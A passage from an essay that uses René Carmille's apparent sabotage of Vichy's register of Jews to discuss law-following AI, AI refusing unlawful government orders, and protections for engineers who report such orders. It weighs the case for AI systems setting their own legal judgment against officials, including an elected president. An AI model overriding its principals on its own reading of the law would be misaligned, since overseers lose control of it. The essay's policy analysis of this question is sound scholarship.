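Lévy (2020), in *Justice pour René Carmille*, argues that Carmille only pretended to cooperate. Lévy was writing in the alumni magazine of the engineering school that both men attended, and he makes no secret of taking Carmille's side. Some of the story is well documented, but much depends on what Carmille intended:

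| Claim | What is documented | What is disputed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| He let the census ask about race as a decoy | The form included question 11 | Lévy says he accepted the question to mislead Vichy; others say he tried to keep it out and failed |
| He kept the answers from being used | Nobody has found any statistics based on them, though they did excuse a few young men from Vichy's youth camps | Whether he altered the machines so that they couldn't record the answers, as popular accounts say |
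| He sabotaged the register of Jews | After more than two years, his service had produced only an unfinished table without names | How much of the delay was deliberate, since he gave his instructions orally and many of the people had no identity number |
| He saved tens of thousands of lives | The police organised raids from their own manual files | What a finished set of cards would have added |

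The last claim is the weakest. The Germans and their French collaborators deported more than 75,000 Jews from France and killed about 72,500 of them. For the largest round-up in Paris, in July 1942, the police mainly used a file they kept by hand.

Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), which made Carmille famous in the United States, contrasts France with the Netherlands, where the population registry was far more efficient and the Germans killed about three-quarters of the country's Jews. But the two countries differed in other ways that affected people's chances of escape. For example, Germany didn't occupy southern France until November 1942.

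Carmille's service also did some of the sorting that his admirers praise him for preventing. In Algeria, which France then ruled, it tested identity numbers whose first digit distinguished Jews, Muslims, foreigners and French people. By Lévy's own account, the army in North Africa later used Carmille's cards to mobilise quickly but in a discriminatory way.

Carmille might have achieved less by refusing openly. Henri Bunle, who ran France's older statistics office, offered twice in the spring of 1941 to collate information about Jews. The authorities turned him down, but they could have gone back to him if Carmille had refused. By staying in his post, Carmille could also protect his secret military file.

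Lévy links Carmille's arrest in February 1944 to his work for a resistance network called Marco Polo, so his delays don't seem to have given him away. He had received a warning but stayed at his post. The Germans tortured him and sent him to Dachau. His chief of staff, Raymond Jaouen, suffocated on the train, and Carmille died of typhus in the camp in January 1945.

One technician may have denied the state a machine-sorted list for more than two years, but he couldn't take away the paper lists the police already had. If machines had replaced the clerks who kept those lists, he would have had far more power to obstruct the raids, and anyone willing to help with the raids would have had far more power to do that.

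Carmille was disloyal by all three standards. Vichy's leaders wanted the register, his office was responsible for processing it, and the law required it. France's new government declared Vichy's laws against Jews void in August 1944, six months after his arrest, but an engineer who followed the law in 1941 would have processed the register on time.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The public would depend less on the courage of people like Carmille if the AI itself refused unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues propose *law-following AI*, which serves the person it works for but won't break the law for them. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their boss, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being caught. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, under which an employee has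 his own duty not to commit fraud, even if his boss tells him to.

The proposal matters most in government, where wrongdoing is often hard to punish afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if an AI system running the prison did the same thing.

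*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants at an August 2025 workshop on the proposal disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI less than they deter human officials. The 2025 article therefore recommends keeping AI out of certain government roles unless someone has shown that it reliably follows the law.

A law-following system would apply the benefit cut and refuse to pick out the ruler's critics. The ruler couldn't frighten it, and it has no family to put on a register. When the law was unclear, it might predict how a court would rule, but it would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge or getting a presidential pardon, since neither would make the act legal.

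A ruler could try to disguise the order. If most of his critics work for charities that receive foreign money, he could tell the system to audit every such charity. Whether that is lawful may depend on his motive, which the system would have to guess. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a human inspector has no time to study ten years of every critic's tax returns, but an AI system could do so and might find a lawful reason to audit most of them.

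O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the most significant objection to these requirements may be that they would slow the government's adoption of AI. A more serious objection, which they list as an open question, is that the ruler may be able to decide what the law means. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If the AI has to accept them, he can have his lawyers declare the audits legal. If it can reject them, whoever configured its legal judgement may overrule an elected president, which is Weber's problem again.

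Somebody has to decide whether the system should follow a law's wording or its purpose, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report. The configuration staff would have a lot of influence over that decision. Courts could correct a bad choice, but the 2025 article warns that one judge's ruling might change how every government system behaves. The article suggests giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

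A ruler with enough power can also change the law, as Vichy did. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law sometimes requires immoral acts. They prefer the law to an AI company's own moral rules because it has more democratic legitimacy, which is a good reason in a democracy but not under a regime like Vichy.

### Protecting engineers who report

A government could instead leave the decision to the engineer and make it safer for her to refuse. US law already protects federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. Since 1998, it has also been a crime for the president, the vice-president or their staff to ask the tax agency to audit a particular taxpayer. An agency employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general, and can go to prison for failing to do so.

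A duty to report gives a frightened engineer an excuse, because she can tell the ruler that she has no choice. It also makes asking one engineer after another riskier for him, since each must report him.

But Congress wrote the 1998 law with people like Walters in mind, and it may not cover an engineer's work as clearly. If the White House asks an engineer to raise the audit score of everyone who gave money to the opposition, it hasn't named a particular taxpayer. She may also work for a contractor rather than the tax agency. A law for configuration staff would have to cover prompts, scores and training data as well as lists of names, and contractors as well as employees.

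The protection would cover only orders that she reasonably believed to be unlawful. It shouldn't let her veto the benefit cut. She could object in writing and ask for other work, but if she stayed on the job, she would have to apply the cut.

The main weakness of a duty to report is that the ruler may control whoever receives the report. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night. Even an independent body may act too slowly. The board that hears federal employees' appeals had too few members to decide any between January 2017 and March 2022. An engineer who lost her job for refusing might have waited years for a ruling, while her replacement could have picked out the ruler's critics in an afternoon.

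Walters could give Nixon's list to Congress, which the opposition controlled. Carmille had no similar institution to turn to, because in July 1940 the French parliament had voted to give Marshal Pétain, Vichy's leader, full powers.

A duty to report would work better alongside law-following AI. The ruler might have to tell someone to remove the system's legal limits before he could get his audits, and an engineer could recognise that order as suspicious more easily than a small change to the audit scores. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, but argues that he couldn't remove all of them alone and may never consider seizing power if he sees no clear opportunity.

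The law could require each report to go to several recipients at once, such as an inspector general, a court and a legislative committee that the opposition chairs. If each independently has a 40 percent chance of burying the report, all three will bury it about 6 percent of the time. If the ruler has chosen all three, they may protect the engineer no better than one would.
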